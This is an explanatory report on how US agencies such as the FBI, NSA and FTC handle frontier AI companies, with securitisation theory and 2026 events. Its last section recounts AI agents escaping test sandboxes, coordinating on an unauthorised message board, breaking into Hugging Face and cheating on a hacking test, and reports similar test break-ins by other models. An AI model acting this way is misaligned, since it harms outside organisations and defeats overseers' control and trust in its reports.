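# How Law Enforcement and National Security Agencies Deal with Frontier AI Companies

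## Which agencies deal with AI companies, and what may each do?

A frontier AI company trains artificial intelligence models that are among the most capable available. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best-known American ones. Such a company's main asset is its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model. Companies sell the use of their models as chatbots and as AI agents, which use software tools to carry out many steps with little human direction. An agent can write and run code, browse the web or log into another computer.

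No single American agency is responsible for AI companies. The FBI, federal prosecutors, intelligence agencies, cyber-defence and testing bodies and a consumer-protection commission all deal with them, mostly under laws and presidential orders older than the industry. Which agency acts depends on what has gone wrong. If a company's own model causes harm, the company is the party under investigation. If someone attacks the company or steals from it, it is a victim. If someone else misuses its product, it is mainly a witness, because it holds the records. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was in all three positions in 2026.

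In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share models and datasets. Around 1 October, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI. He said that developers have "a moral and legal responsibility" to keep their models from carrying out or enabling cyberattacks, both during testing and after release (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). California filed a civil suit against OpenAI in November, according to the Vietnamese newspaper SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*.

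While OpenAI was answering state investigators, it was also helping federal investigators with a separate case. In the same week as the subpoena, its staff found an encrypted audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. ANI's *Saudi National OpenAI engineer arrested for installing covert audio device* reports that federal officers arrested an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, on 9 October. He is presumed innocent. According to Free Press Journal's *Who Is Abdulrahman Alfozan?*, OpenAI coordinated the timing of his dismissal with federal investigators to avoid disrupting their case, and it has no indication that he improperly accessed model weights.

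Misuse by customers is more routine. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) says that OpenAI reported in February 2026 that it had banned accounts linked to romance scammers, influence operations and Chinese law enforcement. Police also ask OpenAI for evidence. The company's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for the content of users' accounts in the first half of 2026, 620 for other user data and 28 emergency requests, up from 75, 224 and 10 in the previous half-year. In that earlier period, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests and one of the 10 emergency requests. OpenAI (2026) requires valid legal process unless it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. The FBI has also used a warrant to obtain a suspect's prompts to Grok, xAI's chatbot. Stanford CIS (2026), a centre for internet law,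 takes this as a further sign that federal investigators' policy is to get a warrant for such data.

### Four kinds of official work

Officials who deal with an AI company may be doing one of four rather different jobs.

Criminal investigators try to establish whether a particular person or company committed a defined offence. They gather evidence that will stand up in court, and prosecutors must usually prove both the act and criminal intent, meaning a state of mind such as knowledge or recklessness. The intent requirement is hard to meet when an AI agent did something nobody told it to do. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, reports that existing law may offer no clear answer on how to hold the developer liable.

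Counterintelligence has a different aim. *Executive Order 12333*, which President Reagan signed in 1981 and later presidents amended, defines it as gathering information and acting against espionage, sabotage and similar activity on behalf of foreign powers, organisations or persons. The definition covers deceiving and exploiting spies as well as stopping them, so a counterintelligence case can succeed without going to court.

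Agencies may collect intelligence without any suspicion of wrongdoing. The same order defines foreign intelligence as information about the capabilities, intentions or activities of foreign governments, organisations and people. If the information concerns Americans, including American companies, agencies may collect it only under procedures that the Attorney General has approved, and inside the United States they must use the least intrusive technique feasible.

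Finally, regulation means setting rules for a whole class of companies and checking that they comply. A regulator can act without suspecting a crime or a foreign power's involvement, and its remedies are usually civil.

The recorder at OpenAI could involve all four kinds of official. Prosecutors charged Alfozan with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. They do not have to prove that he worked for anyone abroad, but counterintelligence officers would mainly want to find out whether he did. When the FBI's director, Kash Patel, announced the arrest, he called protecting such companies one of the bureau's "highest counterintelligence priorities". An intelligence agency might search foreign communications for signs of a sponsor, and a regulator might compare the company's security with its promises to customers. Prosecutors can bring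 a heavier charge if they can show a foreign beneficiary. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that a jury convicted Linwei Ding on seven counts of stealing Google's AI trade secrets for the benefit of China and seven counts of ordinary trade-secret theft.

### "Super intelligence" in official names

On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The order, which Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints in full, applies the new name to the existing statutory definition of AI. So when Patel speaks of "American SI innovation", he means the ordinary work of AI companies. AI developers, however, generally use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. Agencies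 need not rewrite older regulations or contracts, and Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found some still writing "AI" in December.

### The FBI and the Justice Department

The FBI has the widest reach of the American agencies. In September 2026 it published a cybersecurity strategy, its first public one according to The Record's *FBI releases first public cybersecurity strategy*. In it, the FBI cites three legal texts as the basis for its cyber work.

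The FBI investigates hacking, from ransomware gangs to state espionage, under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking law. Executive Order 12333 is the basis for its counterintelligence work inside the country. PPD-41, the White House's *Presidential Policy Directive* (2016) on cyber incidents, sets special arrangements for "significant" incidents, those likely to do demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties or public health and safety. The FBI leads the "threat response" to these incidents. Its agents collect evidence at the victim's site, work out who was responsible, look for other victims and try to disrupt the attacker. The Department of Homeland Security leads the "asset response", helping the victim limit the damage and recover. Government Technology's *Presidential Policy Directive PPD-41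 United States Cyber Incident Coordination* compares the two roles to those of police and firefighters at an arson. PPD-41 gives no agency new powers, and its last section leaves every agency's existing legal authority unchanged.

The FBI describes itself as the only intelligence agency with broad authority over both criminal and national-security threats at home, and it plans to use whichever set of powers will do more damage to an adversary. For an AI company, this has a drawback as well as a benefit, because the agents it lets into its network after a theft work for the same bureau that would investigate any break-ins by the company itself. The FBI says it "pursues the actor, not the victim" and collects only what investigating the crime requires.

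That works well enough when the actor and the victim are different parties. In the Hugging Face break-in, the intruder was software belonging to a company that the FBI would in other cases be protecting. The strategy covers the use of AI by attackers and by the bureau's own analysts, but not an intrusion that a company's AI agent commits without instruction.

The FBI has long dealt with misuse of technology by outsiders, and much of its work here is warning people. In November 2026 it issued an alert about ARTEX, a freely available AI framework that automates stages of a computer break-in. Some intruders using it gained privileged access in under three hours, according to Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm*. The FBI issued a broader public warning on 5 December, according to Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets*.

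The FBI investigates, but the Justice Department, of which it is part, decides whether to prosecute. Local US attorneys bring many of the cases. The US attorney in San Francisco charged Alfozan, and the Justice Department's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) describes the same office's charges against a man who allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at a residence in a plot to kill an AI company's chief executive. The department's National Security Division handles espionage and related prosecutions and applies to a special court for intelligence surveillance orders. Intelligence agencies also need the Attorney General's approval to use any technique inside the country that police would need a warrant to use. The Attorney General must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or a foreign power's agent.

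In June 2026 Trump instructed the department to prioritize enforcing the laws on hacking, identity fraud and wire fraud against "anyone who utilizes AI" to break into computers. The instruction is in Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The quoted phrase fits a criminal who uses a chatbot more easily than a developer whose AI agent went outside the limits of a test.

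### Intelligence, defence and testing bodies

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and oversees the protection of the government's most sensitive computer systems. It may not collect foreign intelligence in order to learn about Americans' domestic activities, so it cannot treat an American AI company as an ordinary target. But Order 14409 gave the NSA a direct role with these companies. The NSA's director decides which AI systems count as "covered frontier models" after classified tests of the systems' hacking ability.

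The Director of National Intelligence coordinates the intelligence agencies, and under PPD-41 the director's office leads intelligence support during a significant incident. The office has no police powers, and its own staff may gather information only openly or from public sources. The current director, Jay Clayton, also leads the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI. CBS News reported the task force's formation in October in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

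The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, protects its own networks and runs counterintelligence for its own components. Its influence over AI companies comes largely from being a customer. Executive Order 12333 allows intelligence agencies, including military ones, to sign contracts with private companies without revealing the sponsor.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, helps organizations respond to cyberattacks. It can issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies, but it can only offer AI companies help and advice. Its capacity to do even that is disputed. After suspected Chinese hackers reportedly got into CIA, FBI and Agriculture Department systems in 2026, Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, called for CISA to be rebuilt.

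The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026) is the government's AI testing centre. It is part of NIST, the federal standards institute, which is in the Commerce Department and not one of the security agencies. The centre tests models by agreement with their developers and cannot punish anyone for a bad result.

Of these agencies, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) comes closest to being a regulator. It enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A senior FTC official told Reuters in September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers over dangers to consumers. Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* calls this the first official American enforcement action to look into rogue AI agents. The same report describes 15 state attorneys general, led by Iowa's,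 seeking information from OpenAI about Hugging Face.

| Body | Main power | Legal basis | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | Investigates hacking, theft and spying; leads threat response | CFAA, PPD-41, Order 12333 | Does not decide on charges or set rules for models |
| Justice Department | Prosecutes; approves intrusive intelligence techniques | Federal criminal law, Order 12333 | Needs an offence that a statute already defines |
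| NSA | Collects foreign signals intelligence; designates covered frontier models | Orders 12333 and 14409 | Cannot make a developer submit a model under Order 14409 |
| CISA | Helps victims recover; directs civilian agencies' cyber defence | PPD-41, Order 14409, statute | Its directives do not bind private companies |
| CAISI | Tests models | Agreements with developers | No enforcement power |
| Director of National Intelligence | Coordinates intelligence agencies | Order 12333, PPD-41 | No police powers |
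| Defense Department | Buys AI; defends its own systems | Order 12333, procurement law | No general authority over private companies |
| FTC | Investigates and sues over unfair or deceptive practices | Federal Trade Commission Act | Cannot bring criminal charges |

### No general licence

None of these bodies has a general power to license AI development, so a company needs no federal permit to train or release a frontier model. In the spring of 2026, some officials had talked about an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that must approve new medicines before they are sold. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* points out that the June order did not take that approach. Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it goes to other trusted partners, but the order states that nothing in that section authorises mandatory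 licensing, preclearance or permits. Congress could still create a licensing power.

Most of the powers in the table therefore apply only after something has happened, such as a break-in, a theft or a deceptive promise. Before then, officials who want to examine a model need the developer's consent, which they often get. Google and Microsoft were among the companies that had agreed to give the government access to models even before the order, according to Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*. But the order does not compel any company to share information about its latest models, as Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) noted on the day of the signing.

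## When does a government treat AI as a security matter?

In January 2025 the Trump administration was dismantling federal controls on AI. In June 2026 its Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign users of its two newest models. Congress had passed no licensing law in between, but officials had come to see frontier models as a security problem. Political scientists have a theory of how this kind of change happens.

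### Securitisation theory

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde argue that an issue becomes a security matter when someone with authority presents it as a threat to the survival of something valued and persuades others to accept exceptional measures. They called this process securitisation. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) breaks it into five parts: the securitising actor who declares the threat, the threat itself, the referent object that is supposedly in danger, the audience that accepts or rejects the claim, and the extraordinary measures. The referent object is usually the state but sometimes humanity as a whole. If the audience accepts the claim, the actor can take measures such as acting in secret or going around normal procedure.

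According to the theory, whether an issue is securitised depends more on whether people are persuaded by the warning than on whether the warning is accurate. Road accidents kill far more people than terrorism does, yet governments respond to road accidents with speed limits and to terrorism with emergency powers. A minister who correctly warns of a grave danger but convinces nobody has not securitised it.

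Critics object that the theory fits emergencies better than routine administration. Much security work consists of tests, forms and audits, which officials carry out without speeches about national survival. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a comparison of American, European and Chinese policy texts, finds that the theory explains why AI reached the security agenda but offers limited insight into how governments then act on the threat, which depends on their institutions. Chinese officials, for example, treat AI threats as challenges to social stability and national development, and regulate comprehensively.

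Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells try to fix the weakness with a distinction from later scholars. Threat-based securitisation justifies exceptional measures by naming an enemy and a direct harm. Risk-based securitisation justifies precautions and safety margins by pointing to conditions that might lead to harm. Both differ from ordinary politics, in which officials trade one good against another. The researchers coded 25 American texts from government bodies, technical organisations and the press. In President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, "regulation" made up about 20% of the coded passages and "militarization" under 2%. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, "regulation" made up about 3% and "militarization" about 11%, and the report mentioned China 696 times.

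The comparison has a weakness, since the two texts come from different kinds of institution and different presidencies, and either could explain the difference. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells consider both explanations and call the partisan one inconclusive. They also measured language, and officials can talk about threats without acting on them.

*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) argues that officials can more easily present abstract dangers from artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI as broadly capable as people, as security threats than dangers from everyday commercial AI. People who use a technology at work can judge frightening claims about it against their own experience, while nobody has direct experience of an AI takeover. We can check the paper's prediction against the events of 2026.

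### Five possible conditions

The theory explains how an issue becomes a security matter but gives little help with when. Five circumstances could plausibly prompt the change:

- a demonstrated dangerous capability, shown in a test or in real use
- harm to the government's own systems
- a foreign rival that could use the technology or overtake the United States in it
- military dependence on a company that might withhold its product
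- public alarm

To test them, we need a definition of a security response that does not rest on rhetoric alone. We count a measure as one if officials justify it by national security and it either gives a security agency a new role or restricts a company outside ordinary rule-making.

### Rivalry with China, 2023 to 2025

The October 2023 order nearly met this definition. It named dangers in biotechnology, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, and it required developers of models above a set threshold to report on their training and test results. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that such requirements are standard in the pharmaceutical and aviation industries, so the government did not need an emergency to justify them.

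Public alarm was the condition most clearly met. Earlier in 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, had published a widely circulated statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rivalry with China was an old theme. Nobody had yet shown a model with the hacking ability that would worry officials in 2026, and the order mostly addressed harms that might come later.

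Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025 and signed a replacement focused on innovation three days later, according to a chronology from Fudan University. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave the race with China as its reason for lifting controls. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) quotes the plan's call to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" so that American companies could innovate faster than their competitors. In December, Trump signed an order against state AI laws, which McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* places in the same series of deregulatory measures.

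*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) explains that once policymakers equate national security with leadership in AI, they can come to see almost any rule as helping a rival. Companies have made this argument too. Amazon told the government that open markets and policies favouring "technological dynamism" best served national security.

Rivalry with China existed under both presidents, before the reporting duties were imposed and before they were repealed, so it cannot by itself explain either decision. Administrations seem to use it to argue for whatever they already prefer.

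### Military dependence

The first coercive security measure of 2026 against a frontier AI company arose from a dispute over how the Pentagon could use its model, not from concerns about hacking. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude in fully autonomous weapons or to spy on Americans. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, insisted that the Pentagon be free to use Claude in any way it considered lawful, and in February he moved to declare the company a supply-chain risk. *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (Boak and O'Brien, 2026) calls this unprecedented for an American company. Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Claude, and in March a federal judge blocked enforcement of that directive.

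The essay *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* sympathises with part of the government's case, that a military which relies on a company's model cannot let the company switch it off during a dispute over usage terms. But the essay argues that the Pentagon could have declined to buy such models, and that they were probably not yet in mission-critical use. If so, officials were reacting to a dependence they expected. There is little evidence of how much the military already depended on the models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence institute RUSI, mentions reports that AI models supported the operation to seize Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, but does not say how much they contributed.

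Dependence, whether actual or expected, led to a lasting policy. A presidential memorandum of 6 June 2026 empowered the government to end contracts with technology suppliers that repeatedly act against administration policy. Klare reads the memorandum as an attempt to prevent another dispute of the same kind.

### The reaction to Mythos

While that dispute was in court, Anthropic announced a model called Mythos, which could find and exploit unknown flaws in software. Officials were already worried. A week before the announcement, Vice President JD Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had questioned the heads of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft about cyberattacks, according to a CNBC report cited by *Axios* (2026).

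On 7 April, the day of the announcement, Bessent and the Federal Reserve's chair, Jerome Powell, called bank chiefs to the Treasury to warn them. Anthropic had said Mythos could exploit weaknesses in "every major operating system and every major web browser", according to Reuters' *Bessent, Powell warn CEOs of cyber risks posed by Anthropic's AI model* (2026), and was limiting access to about 40 technology companies. The president's economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, confirmed the meeting on television, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). *Bessent ve Powell, Anthropic'in yapay zeka modeli Mythos'un siber risklerini bankalarla görüştü* (Gökkoyun and Zengin Okay, 2026) reports that Hassett spoke of definite urgency and said the steps under way included having Anthropic hold back the public release until officials had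 everything clear.

All the elements of the theory appear in these few days. Bessent was the main securitising actor, and the banks were both his audience and part of what he wanted to protect. Mueller (2026), in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries*, traces his concern partly to warnings about the Federal Reserve's payment systems. Neither Klare nor Mueller attributes the policy change to damage AI had already done to a federal system, so the second condition was present only as a fear.

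The claim about Mythos had support from outside Anthropic. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model, called it a "step up" from its predecessors and said it could exploit systems with weak security. Some in the industry suspected a marketing ploy, but David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser and a frequent critic of Anthropic, said the company's warning about cyber risk was "more on the real side".

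The government also wanted the capability for itself. Trump's chief of staff met Anthropic's chief executive on 17 April, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) reports that the administration was seeking wider access to the model. The Pentagon was still trying to shut Anthropic out of its supply chain at the time. By May, a think tank close to Trump had published Mahmood's *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which says that "these product releases are now national security events."

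### From alarm to measures

Even people who agreed that the danger was real disagreed about what to do. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis et al., 2026) describes a turf clash in which Bessent thought a senior White House cyber official was too slow. An executive order was ready in late May, but Trump cancelled the signing after Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg campaigned against it overnight. Trump said he did not want a "blocker" on the American lead over China. Sacks had accepted in April that the threat was real, but he reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted".

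According to Tech Policy Press, the order that Trump signed on 2 June, Executive Order 14409, was nearly identical to the draft, except that it cut the period for voluntary government access before release from 90 days to 30. A few technology executives were therefore an audience whose consent mattered a great deal. Securitisation theory is more useful here than a list of dangers because it separates accepting a threat from accepting a measure, and acceptance of the measure was harder to obtain.

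A law firm's note on Mondaq links the June order to both Mythos and OpenAI's 5.5 Cyber, another hacking-capable model then in limited testing. It also reports officials' frustration at not being consulted while the companies built these systems. A summary by the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) describes the same danger: models that find unknown flaws, write working exploits and run complex operations with little human input. Klare also cites rogue behaviour by AI models as a cause. Earlier laboratory findings may have contributed, but the July break-in at Hugging Face came too late to influence the June order.

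The order was voluntary, but the government's next step was compulsory. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a Mythos-class model for general use. Three days later the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent a letter restricting access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic found it simpler to suspend both models for everyone. According to RUSI, the official grounds concerned technologies "essential to the national security of the United States" and a disagreement over a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Schneider (2026), in *Emergency Pod*, reports that a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, apparently helped prompt the restriction.

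This step fits the theory better than any earlier one. The government acted within days, by private letter, for a reason that outsiders could not examine. The demonstrated capability was the same as in April, but foreigners could now use it.

### Similar risks that drew weaker responses

A dangerous capability and a foreign rival do not seem to be enough to make the US government treat AI as a security matter. In late 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built its own software around a commercially available model and used it to automate most of a hacking operation against about thirty targets, according to RUSI, which relies on Anthropic's account. Yet the AI order that Trump signed that December concerned state laws, not hacking. Events after the July 2026 break-ins are just as hard to explain by these two factors.

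| Date | Event | Conditions clearly present | Federal response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Warnings of extinction from AI | Public alarm, foreign rival | Reporting duties |
| January to July 2025 | New administration | Foreign rival | Repeal, then deregulation |
| Late 2025 | Chinese-run attack using a commercial model | Capability, foreign rival | No new AI security order |
| February 2026 | Anthropic refuses Pentagon terms | Expected military dependence | Supply-chain-risk label |
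| April 2026 | Mythos | Capability, foreign rival, alarm among officials and banks | Urgent warnings, then a voluntary order |
| June 2026 | Jailbreak concern over Fable 5 | Capability, foreign rival | Mandatory cut-off of foreign users |
| From July 2026 | AI agents break into other companies | Capability, public alarm | Voluntary accord, then a task force |

The difference between late 2025 and April 2026 may come down to what officials could do, since a government may need a convenient way to intervene as well as a reason. The Chinese group had used a product already on sale, and the group's skill and tooling mattered as much as the model. Mythos was a new product from an American company, and officials in Washington could call the company's chief executive before the general release.

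Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, argue that American policy wrongly assumes danger grows with the computing power used to train a language model. Adversaries can build weapons-relevant systems for a single task from specialised data and ordinary hardware, and controls aimed at the largest models miss these systems. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are also hard to control, because a letter from the commerce secretary cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied. RUSI finds that these models have nearly caught up with closed ones on some hacking benchmarks but still trail in the hardest kinds of exploitation.

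The government's response to the break-ins from July onwards is harder to explain by a lack of leverage, because the developers were again American companies. The models had entered other organisations' systems, whereas the concern over Fable 5 was about what an adversary might do. But the White House responded on 29 September with an accord in which it asks companies to monitor their models, set up internal oversight teams, hire outside evaluators and make a board committee responsible for the results. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), published by Axios, summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes a specific request that developers keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways. The accord sets no common testing method and names no government auditor.

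Threat-based securitisation needs an enemy, and that was missing here, because a company's own software acting without instruction does not fit that role well. This explanation is inferred from few cases, and there are other possible reasons, such as the lobbying that had already weakened the May draft. Trump also put his intelligence chief in charge of the October task force, which complicates the explanation. Still, the pattern runs against the prediction in *High vs. Low AGI*. Officials moved fastest on concrete dangers involving browser flaws and bank payments, and left the more abstract danger of AI systems escaping control largely to the companies.

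Of the five conditions, a demonstrated capability came before most of the strong steps of 2026 but was not enough on its own. Expected military dependence led to a severe response even without a demonstrated capability. Strong steps did not require harm to the government's own systems. Public alarm is the hardest condition to judge, because it was present in both 2023 and 2026 with different results, and in April the alarm that mattered came from a few officials and bankers.

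### Resilience, or slower development?

Some researchers think that most of the effort should go into something other than restricting models. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) regard advanced AI as transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, with highly capable models remaining widely available. A policy of keeping models out of the wrong hands will therefore sometimes fail, and making models well behaved can be only one defence among many. They call resilience, society's capacity to withstand harms that other defences fail to prevent, the most neglected defence and want reform of the institutions that would have to provide it.

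Their argument builds on Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay in which Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet. A prediction by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark lends it unexpected support. When Anthropic released Mythos to selected companies, Clark predicted that competitors would have similar systems within months and that Chinese open-weight versions would follow a year to a year and a half after that. If he is right, restricting Mythos did little more than allow time for repairs. RUSI worries that focusing on frontier AI draws effort away from basic measures such as proper authentication and resistance to phishing.

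The security response includes some resilience measures, which do not depend on withholding a model from anyone. The June order, as printed in the Federal Register, directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain defensive tools, and sets up a clearinghouse to find and repair software flaws.

Another argument for treating AI as a security matter is the danger of losing control of it. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* argues that nobody knows how to keep humans reliably in control of the most capable systems. It cites the break-ins of 2026, including three in which, Google disclosed, its Gemini model hacked companies during testing in May. Today's models can get into secure corporate systems but are not yet willing or able to do something like shut down the power grid of the north-eastern United States. The paper argues that a pause now would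 give researchers and governments time to solve the control problem before a model can do that kind of damage. The usual objection to a pause is competition with China, so the paper proposes a deal.

The two sides disagree mainly about whether defences can improve as fast as the models do. Kapoor and his colleagues had AI agents do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. They take this as a sign that AI cannot yet do such research by itself, although they plan to repeat the test as models improve. The result counts against the fastest forecasts of self-improving AI, but not against the argument about break-ins, since a model can break into a network if it is merely good at hacking and prone to exceed its limits. Resilience has value even if LawAI is right about control, because a well-defended network keeps out an AI intruder whether a criminal directed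 it or it acted on its own.

A pause would require far more political authority than better defences would. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think that ordinary politics can support reporting and testing duties, but that a government which wanted to register, monitor and control every AI system above a certain capability would probably have to securitise AI first. Because every state has reason to fear an AI that nobody controls, they think measures one government takes for its own safety could protect others and lead to agreements, much as states gave up their own biological weapons programmes before negotiating a ban. But if governments define the threat as losing to a rival, as the Action Plan of 2025 had already done, securitising AI encourages them to race.

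## What happened when AI companies' models broke into other organisations?

Most of the break-ins that prompted the September accord were control incidents, events in which an AI agent, without instruction, takes significant actions that break its operator's limits. The largest and best documented was at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI and outside investigators published separate technical reports about it on 26 August. Reporters and independent researchers have since found activity that neither report covers.

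### Warning signs at OpenAI

In the spring of 2026 OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. It ran them as agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to restrict what the agents could reach. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 12 May an agent that could not find a file it needed left a note in a shared software service, asking for the file. Other agents found the note and added their own, turning the service into an unauthorised message board.

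The first known contact with Hugging Face came a day later, on 13 May. OpenAI disclosed in its technical report that an agent looking for a biology file had searched the site with a user's exposed credential. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found evidence that OpenAI's agents had also taken over two user accounts and sent oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers. He and other researchers thought this looked like an attempt to map the network for ways in, although they saw no evidence that it succeeded. Reuters' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* quotes him as saying that catching this in May could have prevented the July break-in. OpenAI replied that it had disclosed the 13 May event and had told Hugging Face privately about the activity he flagged.

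By 26 May agents had reached the open internet from sandboxes that were supposed to prevent it. An internal team noticed some of this activity and the message board at about that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity inside OpenAI's research network. Staff traced it to ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and saw that the agents were using the message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

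A week later, the agents overloaded the shared service and it failed. The security team rebuilt it, which happened to erase the message board, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the failure did not know about the board or understand its significance. So some employees had seen the important signs before the break-in, but the people deciding whether to restart the tests had not connected them.

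### The intrusion and the call to the FBI

The agents regained internet access within about a day. Reuters' sources date the attempted escape to around 9 July. According to OpenAI's chronology, agents reached the public internet on 8 July and another agent got past the network controls on the night of the 9th. Agents then inferred that Hugging Face might hold material related to their test. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into the systems that run its live service, executed code on 41 of the units that process users' datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories.

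Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, with help from AI that sorts security alerts. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack material. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own computers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the whole attack and that the company did not know which model the system used. The company had also reported the incident to "law enforcement agencies", which it did not name.

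OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI's security staff to the agents, which had by then gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. On 20 July the staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. They warned Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials because of the break-in. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. The two companies had been investigating the same incident, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that it was responsible.

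By then Hugging Face had called the FBI. Reuters' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, citing unnamed sources, places the call before OpenAI alerted Hugging Face. The notice of 16 July points to an earlier date, since the "law enforcement agencies" it mentions very probably included the FBI. The bureau therefore probably knew by 16 July, and almost certainly by the 20th. OpenAI complained of "several inaccuracies" in Reuters' story without identifying them, but its own technical report supports the order of events, in which Hugging Face went to the authorities about an unknown intruder days before OpenAI connected its agents to the attack.

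What the FBI did with the information is not public. The FBI declined to comment, and Reuters could not establish whether the bureau had opened an investigation.

### The scale and the purpose of the attack

Hugging Face's log of the attacker's actions contained more than 17,000 events. OpenAI asked two AI research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. In a summary of their findings, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and that 700 of them joined the attack. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

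The damage was small relative to the amount of activity. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account that says the agents accessed no customer content except five datasets, whose names suggest a connection with hacking tests. The agents also took credentials for Hugging Face's internal services. OpenAI (2026) added in updates to its first disclosure that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services.

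OpenAI first said that the agents broke into another company to get the answers to the test. According to the August reports, however, most of the agents already had an answer, which they had obtained by cheating. They had read that the scoring system would also check how they found it, and much of the attack was an attempt to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not make that check, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

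### More break-ins come to light

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to examine more than 141,000 of its own test runs. On 30 July it reported three cases in which Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems, the earliest in April, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. A much larger search found a fourth case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Anthropic says it notified everyone affected.

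The same outside contractor had built all four tests. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the tests, leaving the connection live. In one case, the model was supposed to attack a fictional company but compromised the website of a real one with the same name, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Like OpenAI, Anthropic was testing its models without the safeguards it puts on public products.

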